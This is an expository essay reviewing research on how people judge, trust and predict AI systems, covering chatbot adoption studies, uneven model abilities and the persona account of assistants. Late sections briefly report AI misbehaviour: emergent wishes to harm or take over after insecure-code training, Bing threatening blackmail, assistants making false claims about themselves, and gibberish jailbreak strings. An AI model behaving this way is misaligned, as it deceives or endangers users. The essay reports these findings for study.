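Many companies had tried chat before. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that as many as a million bots for tasks such as booking flights appeared on Kik, Slack and Facebook Messenger between 2015 and 2019. The interface was familiar, since people typed to these bots in the same apps they used to text their friends, but they abandoned all but a handful of such systems. One exception was Xiaoice, which Microsoft marketed as an "empathetic ear" and which attracted millions of monthly users.

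The voice assistants of the 2010s had an even more familiar interface, because people already knew how to ask a question aloud. Apple announced that people could "Ask Siri and get the answer back almost instantly". In the interview studies that Khadpe and colleagues review, users of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa expected more than the assistants could do. Jokes hidden in the software raised expectations further, because witty replies suggested abilities the assistants lacked. After running into the limits several times, people used the assistants only for menial tasks they were sure would work. This habit becomes under-reliance if the assistant later improves.

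Unlike the API, which was capable but gave the public little access to chat, these bots offered chat with little ability. Neither got far with the general public compared with ChatGPT, which suggests that a familiar interface helps adoption most when the system can do what people ask. The comparison is loose because the products also differed in price, purpose and decade.

### Getting people to try a system and getting them to stay

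Khadpe and colleagues ran experiments on how comparing a system to something familiar affects people before and after they use it. They asked each participant to plan a trip from Montreal with a chatbot, which they described as "modeled after" something, such as a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. The participant then chatted with the bot until they had chosen two flights and a hotel.

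The researchers had hired five customer-support workers to play the bot, using a fixed database of flights and hotels, and did not tell them which description each participant had seen. This technique, known as Wizard of Oz, kept the quality of the service roughly the same across the groups. The researchers excluded the few participants who suspected they were chatting with a human.

Afterwards, participants rated their willingness to keep using the service from 1 to 5. Those who had expected low competence averaged 4.25, and those who had expected high competence averaged 3.42. In a second experiment with more descriptions, the service averaged 4.42 when described as a toddler and 3.35 when described as a trained professional. Ratings for the descriptions in between did not differ reliably from each other, so most of the benefit came from expecting a toddler.

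In a third experiment, 80 new people rated how likely they were to try each system, but did not get to use it. The order reversed: the trained professional, which people had been least inclined to keep using, now scored highest at 3.35, while the toddler scored 1.63. Descriptions that people rated as warm also scored higher than cold ones with similar competence.

Khadpe and colleagues explain the later ratings with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it departs from their expectations. Suppose a bot finds a traveller a flight but apologises that it doesn't know about checked luggage. She will still be impressed if she expected a toddler, but will count the apology as a failure if she expected a travel professional. The rival view, assimilation theory, predicts that high expectations make the experience seem better. The results for warmth fitted that view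 somewhat better, since people were more willing to cooperate with a bot they had expected to be warm, and spent about four minutes longer with it.

Contrast can therefore lead people to try a system because its interface is familiar, then stop using it. In this study, however, participants on average found the bot better than they expected. Usability ratings rose from 3.10 before use to 3.58 afterwards among those who expected high competence, and from 2.41 to 4.02 among those who expected low competence. The experiment shows that modest expectations help when a system performs well. It didn't test what happens when a system falls short of its description, which is the usual complaint about voice assistants.

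Participants also talked to the bot for only 15 to 20 minutes, and their stated intention to use it again doesn't show that they would have returned the next week. Everyone used the same chat window and only a phrase describing the bot changed, so the study can't show what effect the window had. The researchers paid people to use a bot that many of them would otherwise have ignored. Suppose 60% of a thousand people try a chatbot described as a professional and 40% of those keep it, which leaves 240 users. If only 20% try one described as a toddler and 80% of those keep it, that leaves 160. A company that wants the most users might therefore reasonably choose the professional description, even if it disappoints more people.

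Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people by describing a bot as competent, then lowering their expectations as soon as they start using it, for example with a warning that the bot is still learning. With his robust design, Edison instead promised only what gas lighting already did, which left room to exceed expectations.

### What daily users report

In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) analysed a survey about searching for information, answered by 173 American adults who had kept using ChatGPT. Of these, 113 used both ChatGPT and Google every day. The other 60 used Google daily but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

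| Average agreement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, despite errors | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite errors | 3.52 | 2.72 |

The difference in trust in Google could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are too large to be explained that way. Daily users of both trusted ChatGPT more, found it more human-like and were more willing to trade accuracy for ease or human-likeness. Their willingness was slight, since 3.5 is halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree". Each of the two statements about this trade-off also combines a reason with a risk, so someone could disagree because she won't tolerate errors or because she doesn't find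 ChatGPT easier to use.

The survey can't show that human-likeness brought people to ChatGPT or made them trust it. Yazan and colleagues leave the direction of the relationships open. As in the British survey of trust in language models, use may have built trust or trust may have encouraged use. Enthusiasm for new technology could also explain all of these answers. Age may also matter, because people over 55 made up 27% of the Google-only group and 14% of the other. The sample excluded anyone who said they never used ChatGPT, so people who had tried it and given up are largely missing.

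The answers also don't establish over-reliance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who use both tools every day may ask ChatGPT first and check the answer on Google, in which case an occasional error does them little harm. Some of ChatGPT's appeal also had nothing to do with conversation. When the Google-only group chose what they preferred about ChatGPT's design, their most common answer was the lack of ads.

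Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues that comes closer to testing causation. People who searched with ChatGPT enjoyed it more than those who used Google, though both groups did about equally well on the tasks overall. This supports the idea that chat makes people want to return. But ChatGPT gave finished answers while Google gave links, so the experiment changed the content as well as the format.

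### Slower progress in business

Businesses have adopted language models more slowly than individuals have. According to Altman, copywriting was the only kind of business that GPT‑3 could support in 2020, and by the time of GPT‑3.5 there were perhaps eight. In February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI reported over 9 million paying business users, or about one for every hundred people who used ChatGPT each week. This figure understates use at work, because many employees use personal accounts.

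A familiar chat window removes only some of the obstacles to adopting AI. Altman complained in 2025 about large companies whose information security council meets once a year to decide which applications to allow. He has a commercial interest in faster adoption, but the obstacle he describes is real. The chat window spares employees from learning a new program, but their company still has to decide what data they may enter and who will check the answers.

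## How do people judge what an AI system can do?

When a company lets its staff use a language model through a chat window, each person decides which tasks to give it. They can't test the model on everything first, so they try a few tasks and generalize. A manager who gets a good summary of her meeting notes may then ask for a reply to an angry client, although summarizing is only loosely related to calming someone down.

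People judge AI systems much as they judge each other, by inferring some abilities from others. This usually works with people, since someone who can explain a tax treaty can almost certainly add up a column of figures. But the abilities of language models are much less even, so people who make the same inference will sometimes trust a model with work it can't do, and sometimes not give it work it could have done well.

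### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people generalize about a model. After someone sees a model f answer a question x′, the function gives b(x|x′, f), the probability she assigns to f answering another question x correctly. She might expect a model that can do college physics to manage elementary mathematics, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

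These beliefs affect which questions people give to the model. Vafa and colleagues write h(x|f) for the share of a model's use that goes to question x. People might, for example, use the model for every question on which their belief exceeds 90%. If t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then the model's deployed performance is

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions. This is the proportion of right answers among the questions people choose to ask. A benchmark instead puts the same questions to every model. If one model gets everything right that its rival does, and more besides, it can't score lower than the rival on a benchmark, but it can have lower deployed performance.

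Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who has 300 questions, 100 each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can answer only the arithmetic questions, and the user realizes this. Model B can answer the arithmetic and multivariable questions but fails on the single-variable ones. Students learn single-variable calculus first, so a user who has seen Model B solve multivariable problems may well trust it with all 300 questions.

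| | Questions it can answer | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Deployed performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

Whether B is worse than A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. B gives the user 100 more right answers than A and 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. A is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

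Deployed performance also doesn't measure abilities that people leave unused. Suppose another user first tries B on a single-variable problem, sees it fail, and from then on uses it only for arithmetic. Its deployed performance is now 100%, but she goes without 100 correct answers to multivariable problems that B would have given her. Her under-reliance is 50% by the count used earlier.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible whenever one model gets right everything that another does and neither is always right or always wrong. In every such case, the weaker model performs better under some pattern of use. The proof does not establish how often this happens, which depends on how people actually generalize.

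### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues asked people online to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

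In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions left the estimate unchanged. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements in all. Given one pair that had changed minds and one that hadn't, BERT would correctly identify which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalizations are therefore fairly consistent, even if they are wrong.

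People changed their estimates of what a model could do more often after a mistake than after a success. BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to raise people's estimates of a model's ability in chemistry, while a wrong answer was more likely to lower them. This makes sense when judging people, since anyone who knows chemistry can name colours.

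Sometimes people's generalizations failed badly. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly answered a question about which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, when one had stabbed a man and the other had taken away his son's games.

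Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well the beliefs matched its results, and varied how much weight they gave to wrong answers. For a user who would rely on a model whenever she thought it was more likely to be right than wrong, GPT‑4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. But for a user who needed to be 99% sure, GPT‑4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392.

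Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the gap is only 0.013 and the beliefs are simulated.

At the 99% setting, the score also gives GPT‑4 no credit for getting fewer questions wrong, because each model's score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions that model got wrong. Someone choosing a model for risky work would also care about the total number of mistakes.

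### When human difficulty is a poor guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a more specific account of how people generalize. They argue that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, and call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person attributes to a task is

λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its difficulty for the AI),

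where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who projects completely.

Projection matters because people use difficulty to infer ability. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 10%. The strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem, but a teacher learns almost nothing from a correct answer to an easy one. Mistakes are more informative on easy problems, because the weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one. This reasoning works for students, but it will mislead people about an AI system if different problems are difficult for the system than for people.

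Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average participant. But how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. It failed roughly a fifth of both the easiest and the hardest problems.

The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions about which problems ChatGPT had solved, and 222 others for predictions about a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, which was very close to its actual accuracy. But they expected it to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They trusted it too much on the easy problems and too little on the hard ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average. A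 questionnaire asking how much they trusted ChatGPT at mathematics would not have revealed either error.

A problem's difficulty for humans affected people's expectations of ChatGPT less than their expectations of a person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, expectations fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and more than 6 for a human. Part of this difference seems to come from a belief that machines are better at mathematics in general, because the participants who were most optimistic about humans showed nearly the same pattern as those judging ChatGPT.

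Participants also saw ChatGPT's result on one problem before revising their prediction about another. The estimates imply that their confidence rose about 13 points more when ChatGPT solved a very hard problem than when it solved a very easy one, and fell about 5 points more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Neither adjustment was justified, because a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict ChatGPT's performance.

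How difficult people find a task is sometimes a good guide to how well a model will do it. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of natural science experiments more accurately when human experts considered those outcomes easier to predict. The experts' ratings also separated good predictions from bad ones better than the models' own stated confidence did. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that in mathematics and programming, what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what humans judge to be difficult. The researchers could estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity before it produced any output, but ordinary users have no access to that activity. Projecting human difficulty onto a model therefore helps with some kinds of work and misleads with others, and users don't know in advance which kind they have.

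### Changing how the AI looks

In the experiments described so far, every participant saw the AI presented in the same way. These experiments show that people generalize wrongly, but we can't conclude from them that a chat window or any other familiar form is the cause. Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment that varied the presentation.

Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a random person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus. The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

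Some participants encountered an AI with a human name, Morgan, a human-like logo, and answers that appeared as though someone were typing them. Others encountered a "black box" described without any human references.

| Final choice | Expected right answers (of 20) | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
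| AI for nothing, or for easy problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

The expected totals are calculated from the success rates, and the last row's percentages by subtraction. More than twice as many people overused the AI when it looked human. This is some of the most direct evidence that a human-like presentation can distort trust, but it has weaknesses. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced overuse, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so for the second sample they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI, although the difference in overuse remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the experiment can't isolate the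 effect of the name, the typing or the wording.

Judging by the expected totals, overuse was also the smaller mistake here. Giving the AI everything meant about one fewer right answer in 20, while giving it nothing meant more than four fewer. With other success rates, overuse could easily be the larger mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory explains how both mistakes can last. A person who projects completely believes in a single scale of ability. If she sees the AI beat humans at hard problems, she concludes that it beats them at easy ones too, and uses it for everything. If she starts out pessimistic and never uses it, she sees no results that could change her mind. The theory predicts that such a person will never settle on using the AI for only one kind of problem. But 55% of participants did so even with the human-like AI, so most people evidently don't project completely.

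### Strange mistakes and lost users

People can also lose trust in a system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of questions that have human-approved answers, and shows the answer to the closest match. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about a different question.

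Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless to her, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, other parents had rated the two answers as about equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable.

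They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two bad ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes caused an 80% larger drop in how often participants expected Dewey to be right, and a 75% larger drop in trust. Participants could then take a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the reasonable-mistake group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the unreasonable-mistake group (about 6) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

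Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because Dewey measures the similarity of texts differently from how a human would and most of its answers are useful. The participants could not have known this from the five answers they had seen, two of which were useless. When a system recommends baby food to someone shopping for a car seat, it is reasonable to wonder what else it gets wrong. Still, parents would notice such an answer immediately, whereas people who judge an AI system by how human its mistakes look may be more forgiving of a plausible answer that contains a wrong fact.

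### One ability or many?

The parents drew conclusions about a whole chatbot from two mistakes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined how strongly people expect an AI's different abilities to go together. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then learned both real scores.

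The researchers chose different language models for different topics so that the AI players' scores in each topic were similar to the human players' scores. The scores themselves therefore gave no reason to think that an AI's abilities were more closely linked than a person's.

The researchers analysed the estimates using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on the player's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They compared a version where participants credit the other player with one general ability to a version with a separate ability for each topic. The second fitted better for both humans and AI, so people did notice strengths and weaknesses. But participants expected skill in one topic to carry over to the others much more for an AI than for a person.

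Participants paired with a weak AI at first underestimated it in mathematics and video games and overestimated it in the other two topics. As they saw disappointing scores, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics, including the two where their estimates were already too low.

Without feedback, people also expected the AI to beat their own score by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, compared with 0.8 points for another person. Their estimates for the AI depended less on how well they thought they had done than their estimates for the other person did. They seem to picture AI as cleverer than a person and more consistent across subjects, which complicates the idea that they simply judge it by rules they learned from other people.

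The results may seem to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers had no effect on expectations about unrelated questions. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. A single answer about a television sitcom gives people little reason to change their minds about a system's arithmetic, whereas a score out of 12 gives them more to generalize from.

### How uneven are current systems?

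The models in these experiments are several generations old, and current ones fail at far fewer simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

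The questions come in families of four close variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variations right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. This estimate averaged 85.8% for the same five models. A user who has seen a model answer one of these questions correctly may therefore still see it get the next one wrong.

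The human volunteers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so on a single try the best models probably do better than an average person. The test also included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes models look less reliable at simple questions than they generally are.

The mistakes clustered in particular kinds of question. If they had been random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. Because of the clustering, the actual figure was much higher. Across the 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

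Tests aimed at known weaknesses produce larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) gave models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. GPT‑5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced all six tested, so these scores may be out of date.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap within programming. The best models solved all 80 of its problems in Python or JavaScript, but no more than 11.2% of them in any of the obscure languages tested. Some drop is expected, since a human programmer would also struggle at first with an unfamiliar language, but a user who had seen only the Python results would be unlikely to expect one this large.

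*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes such gaps to training data. Developers train models mostly on records of what people write and do, and these capture little of the thinking involved, such as noticing that an approach isn't working. The researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including draggable pieces, but usually filled the app with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the puzzles worked. The explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a thesis, and the researchers have not yet trained a model on the missing data.

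The same paper suggests a less obvious way people can go wrong when they generalize from other people to AI. Researchers measure how long a task would take a human, then find the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time and the length at which it succeeds half the time. The second length has been about five times the first for leading models since GPT‑4, compared with about 25 times for people. Suppose an AI and a contractor both complete one-hour jobs 80% of the time. On these figures, the AI would complete half of jobs that take about five hours, while the contractor would complete half of jobs that take about 25 hours. A client who judged the AI by their experience with contractors would therefore expect too much of it on longer jobs.

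Learning the weaknesses of one AI system may also help users judge another, because different systems can have similar abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimated eight abilities in six systems from Google and OpenAI, the most recent being Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six had much the same profile, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions and reasoning about objects. The comparison between abilities is rough, however, because the researchers' scales don't guarantee that a given level of planning, for example, is as demanding as the same level of language.

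### Learning where a model works

If people could see where a model was reliable, uneven ability would be a much smaller problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why an average score doesn't show them this. He compares a model to a bridge whose pylons are its knowledge and whose spans are the gaps where its answers are guesses. Longer spans sag more. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. If she considers an experienced average over 6 metres unsafe, relying on the official average will lead her to cross a bridge she ought to avoid.

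Gans's full model replaces the bridge with a line of possible tasks. The model knows the answers at random points along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. At a task x between two neighbouring known points a and b, its expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a),

which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. The average gap between known points is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps cover more of the line. The average error is then 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. A user who can't tell where the gaps are should adopt the model only if she can tolerate an average error that large.

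Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but she still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. In this model, a more capable system makes smaller errors everywhere but is just as uneven relative to its average. This conclusion assumes that new knowledge lands at random. But developers also look for particular failures and train their models to avoid them, which would fill some of the largest gaps first. Gans treats this as a separate kind of improvement.

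A user who knows which tasks a model handles reliably does better than one who simply trusts or distrusts it. She can use it for those tasks and avoid the rest, so even a mostly unreliable model has some value to her. A user who doesn't know may sensibly refuse to use the model at all, but then loses its help on the tasks it does well. Gans shows that learning from experience where a model is reliable is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

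The few experiments on this suggest that experience helps but leaves large errors. In the trivia study, people adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. After 16 sets, they still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points above an equally good human, and had not worked out how much its scores varied by topic. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, a third of the people who used the human-like AI were still overusing it after 60 decisions. Both experiments were short, and people who use a model every day for months may learn far more. But unlike most users, participants found out immediately whether each answer, or set of answers, was right. A manager who sends a client an AI-written letter may never learn that it contained a mistake.

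People can first test a model on questions with known answers, but the results may not carry over to other questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that general expertise in the subject didn't explain the variation. A model that predicts one thing well about a group of people may predict another badly.

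What users learn about a system can also go out of date, as it did when Anthropic upgraded Claude's voice mode. Mineault and colleagues note that developers might have fixed the chess problem in their example by the time anyone reads about it.

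## Is a person a good model for predicting an AI system?

People who judge an AI's abilities by human standards make predictable mistakes, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with mathematics problems. But users also have to predict how an AI will behave. Someone who pastes an angry email into a chat window has some idea of the tone the reply will take, and someone who lets an agent (an AI system that takes actions for a user) book a holiday has some idea of how it will weigh price against comfort. Both users are probably imagining roughly what a person would do, and there is a serious argument that they should.

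### Predicting by beliefs and goals

An engineer could in principle work out when an alarm clock will ring from the physics of its parts. Its owner can predict this more easily by assuming that the clock works as designed. Neither method helps much against a chess program, whose calculations are too long for even its programmers to follow. Yet a good player can often guess its next move by supposing that it wants to win, knows the position, and will do whatever best serves that aim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. It means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour.

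The stance doesn't require the chess program to feel anything. People often use a mild version of it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) gives the example of someone who says the thermostat "thinks it's too cold in here" but doesn't expect to discuss the weather with it. This limit is less clear with chatbots, which can hold that conversation. A user can still predict that a chatbot will apologize when insulted without believing that the insult hurt it. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, emotional or first-person wording does not establish that anyone is having an experience.

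Most users have no practical alternative to the intentional stance. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. Knowing that it continues text doesn't help a user predict whether it will agree to write her resignation letter in verse. Assuming that it is trying to help and knows what she has told it gives her a prediction straight away. The difficulty is choosing the right beliefs and goals to attribute to it, because an assistant's goal is less obvious than a chess program's.

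### The assistant as a character

One proposal is to predict a chatbot's behavior from the beliefs and goals of a fictional character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can turn a text-predicting model into a chatbot in two steps. Software first arranges for the user's text and the model's to alternate. The developer then adds a passage before the conversation, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next, so the paper describes the chatbot as playing a role. Users can talk about what it "knows" or "wants" as they would about a character in a play, without attributing beliefs to the model underneath.

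Some of a model's odd answers can make sense if we imagine a person speaking at an earlier date. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and the model can't look anything up. Asked who the champions are, it may confidently name France, who won in 2018. A knowledgeable and helpful person today would either know the right answer or admit to being out of date, but in 2018 such a person would also have named France.

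Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea further in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan. A model that learns to continue text by and about people has to represent what those people are like. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of David's goals. Later training selects one character from the many the model can produce and refines it. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and they think users are mostly dealing with it when they chat.

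Some of the best evidence for this view comes from training experiments. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and its responses began to include stated desires to harm people or take over the world. Nothing about programming explains this, but a person who slips security holes into a client's software is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so training on such examples favours a malicious character. When researchers changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in the school play.

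There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers found a pattern of activity that represents being an AI assistant. The same pattern appears in models that have not yet had assistant training, where it represents helpful, professional kinds of people. When the researchers pushed a model's activity in the opposite direction, the model seemed to stop identifying itself as an AI.

Thinking about people therefore explains results that thinking about code or text would not. But explaining a result is easier than predicting it, and Marks and colleagues mostly apply their account to findings other researchers had already published.

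### What the human model predicts well

A human model seems to work best for predicting an AI system's tone and social responses. Claude produces expressions of distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and of joy when it completes a difficult piece of debugging. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. A user would have expected much of this by imagining a person in the same position, but none of it by imagining a calculator.

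Marks and colleagues don't know of anything in Claude's later training that would directly encourage these emotional expressions, so they attribute them to the human characters in the training text. Friendliness has a simpler explanation. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the same work, the company trains Claude to chat conversationally and respond warmly. Someone who expects a kind reply will usually be right, partly because of this training.

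All this evidence is about how assistants behave, and it comes from people who build one and say they have found the idea useful. They didn't test how often users correctly predict an assistant's tone. Users would probably do well, but the test would be worth running. Whether a warm tone makes people trust the answers more is a separate question that researchers have studied much more thoroughly.

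The human characters in the training text also lead assistants to make false statements about themselves. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported that it had run code on its own MacBook. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A person might say these things, so thinking of the assistant as a person predicts its wording rather well, but a customer who believed the delivery promise would have been misled.

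### Where the character breaks down

A person who agrees to play 20 questions thinks of an object, keeps it in mind, and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play the same game without ever settling on an object. At each turn it produces an answer consistent with the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names something that fits them all. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to check. If the user asks the chatbot to generate its final reply again, it will sometimes name an entirely different object that fits the answers equally well. (A developer could easily fix this by having the model write an object down in hidden notes at the start.)

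On the role-play account, which treats a chatbot as playing a character, the chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has learned a part, because each exchange adds to the script and can change the role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. On this account, those conversations had come to resemble familiar kinds of story, such as one about a rejected lover or a rogue AI, and the model continued them accordingly. A hotel receptionist who is polite at nine o'clock will almost certainly be polite at ten, but users who expect the same steadiness from a chatbot may be wrong, especially after a long and emotional conversation.

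Many of a model's mistakes are also unlike a person's. Models capable of advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that got models to comply with harmful requests when added to them, though such strings would not persuade a person.

Marks and colleagues think most such cases are compatible with their account. They compare the model to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have intended the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. In the second case, the mistake reveals nothing about the character. Similarly, an assistant that miscounts letters may be a competent character portrayed by a model that can't count them.

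This is reasonable, but it makes the account less useful for prediction. If human-like behaviour comes from the character and strange behaviour from the model's failure to portray it, a user still cannot tell in advance which she will get. As a rough rule, the account suggests that imagining a person helps predict what an assistant will attempt and how, but is little help in predicting whether it will succeed.

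Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, and someone who knew only the Assistant could be badly surprised by what the model does.

One of their own experiments shows how hard it is to say where the character's influence ends. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many such messages, the version without assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probabilities.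 So the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Someone who pictures Claude as a person at the other end of a chat would not expect it to influence the result of the user's coin toss.

### What people expect an AI to choose

Tone matters less when an agent is spending a user's money. The user then needs to know what the agent will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) directly tested how well people can predict that. They recruited 300 American adults in January 2025 and had them make nine decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, which earned them tokens worth a tenth of a cent each.

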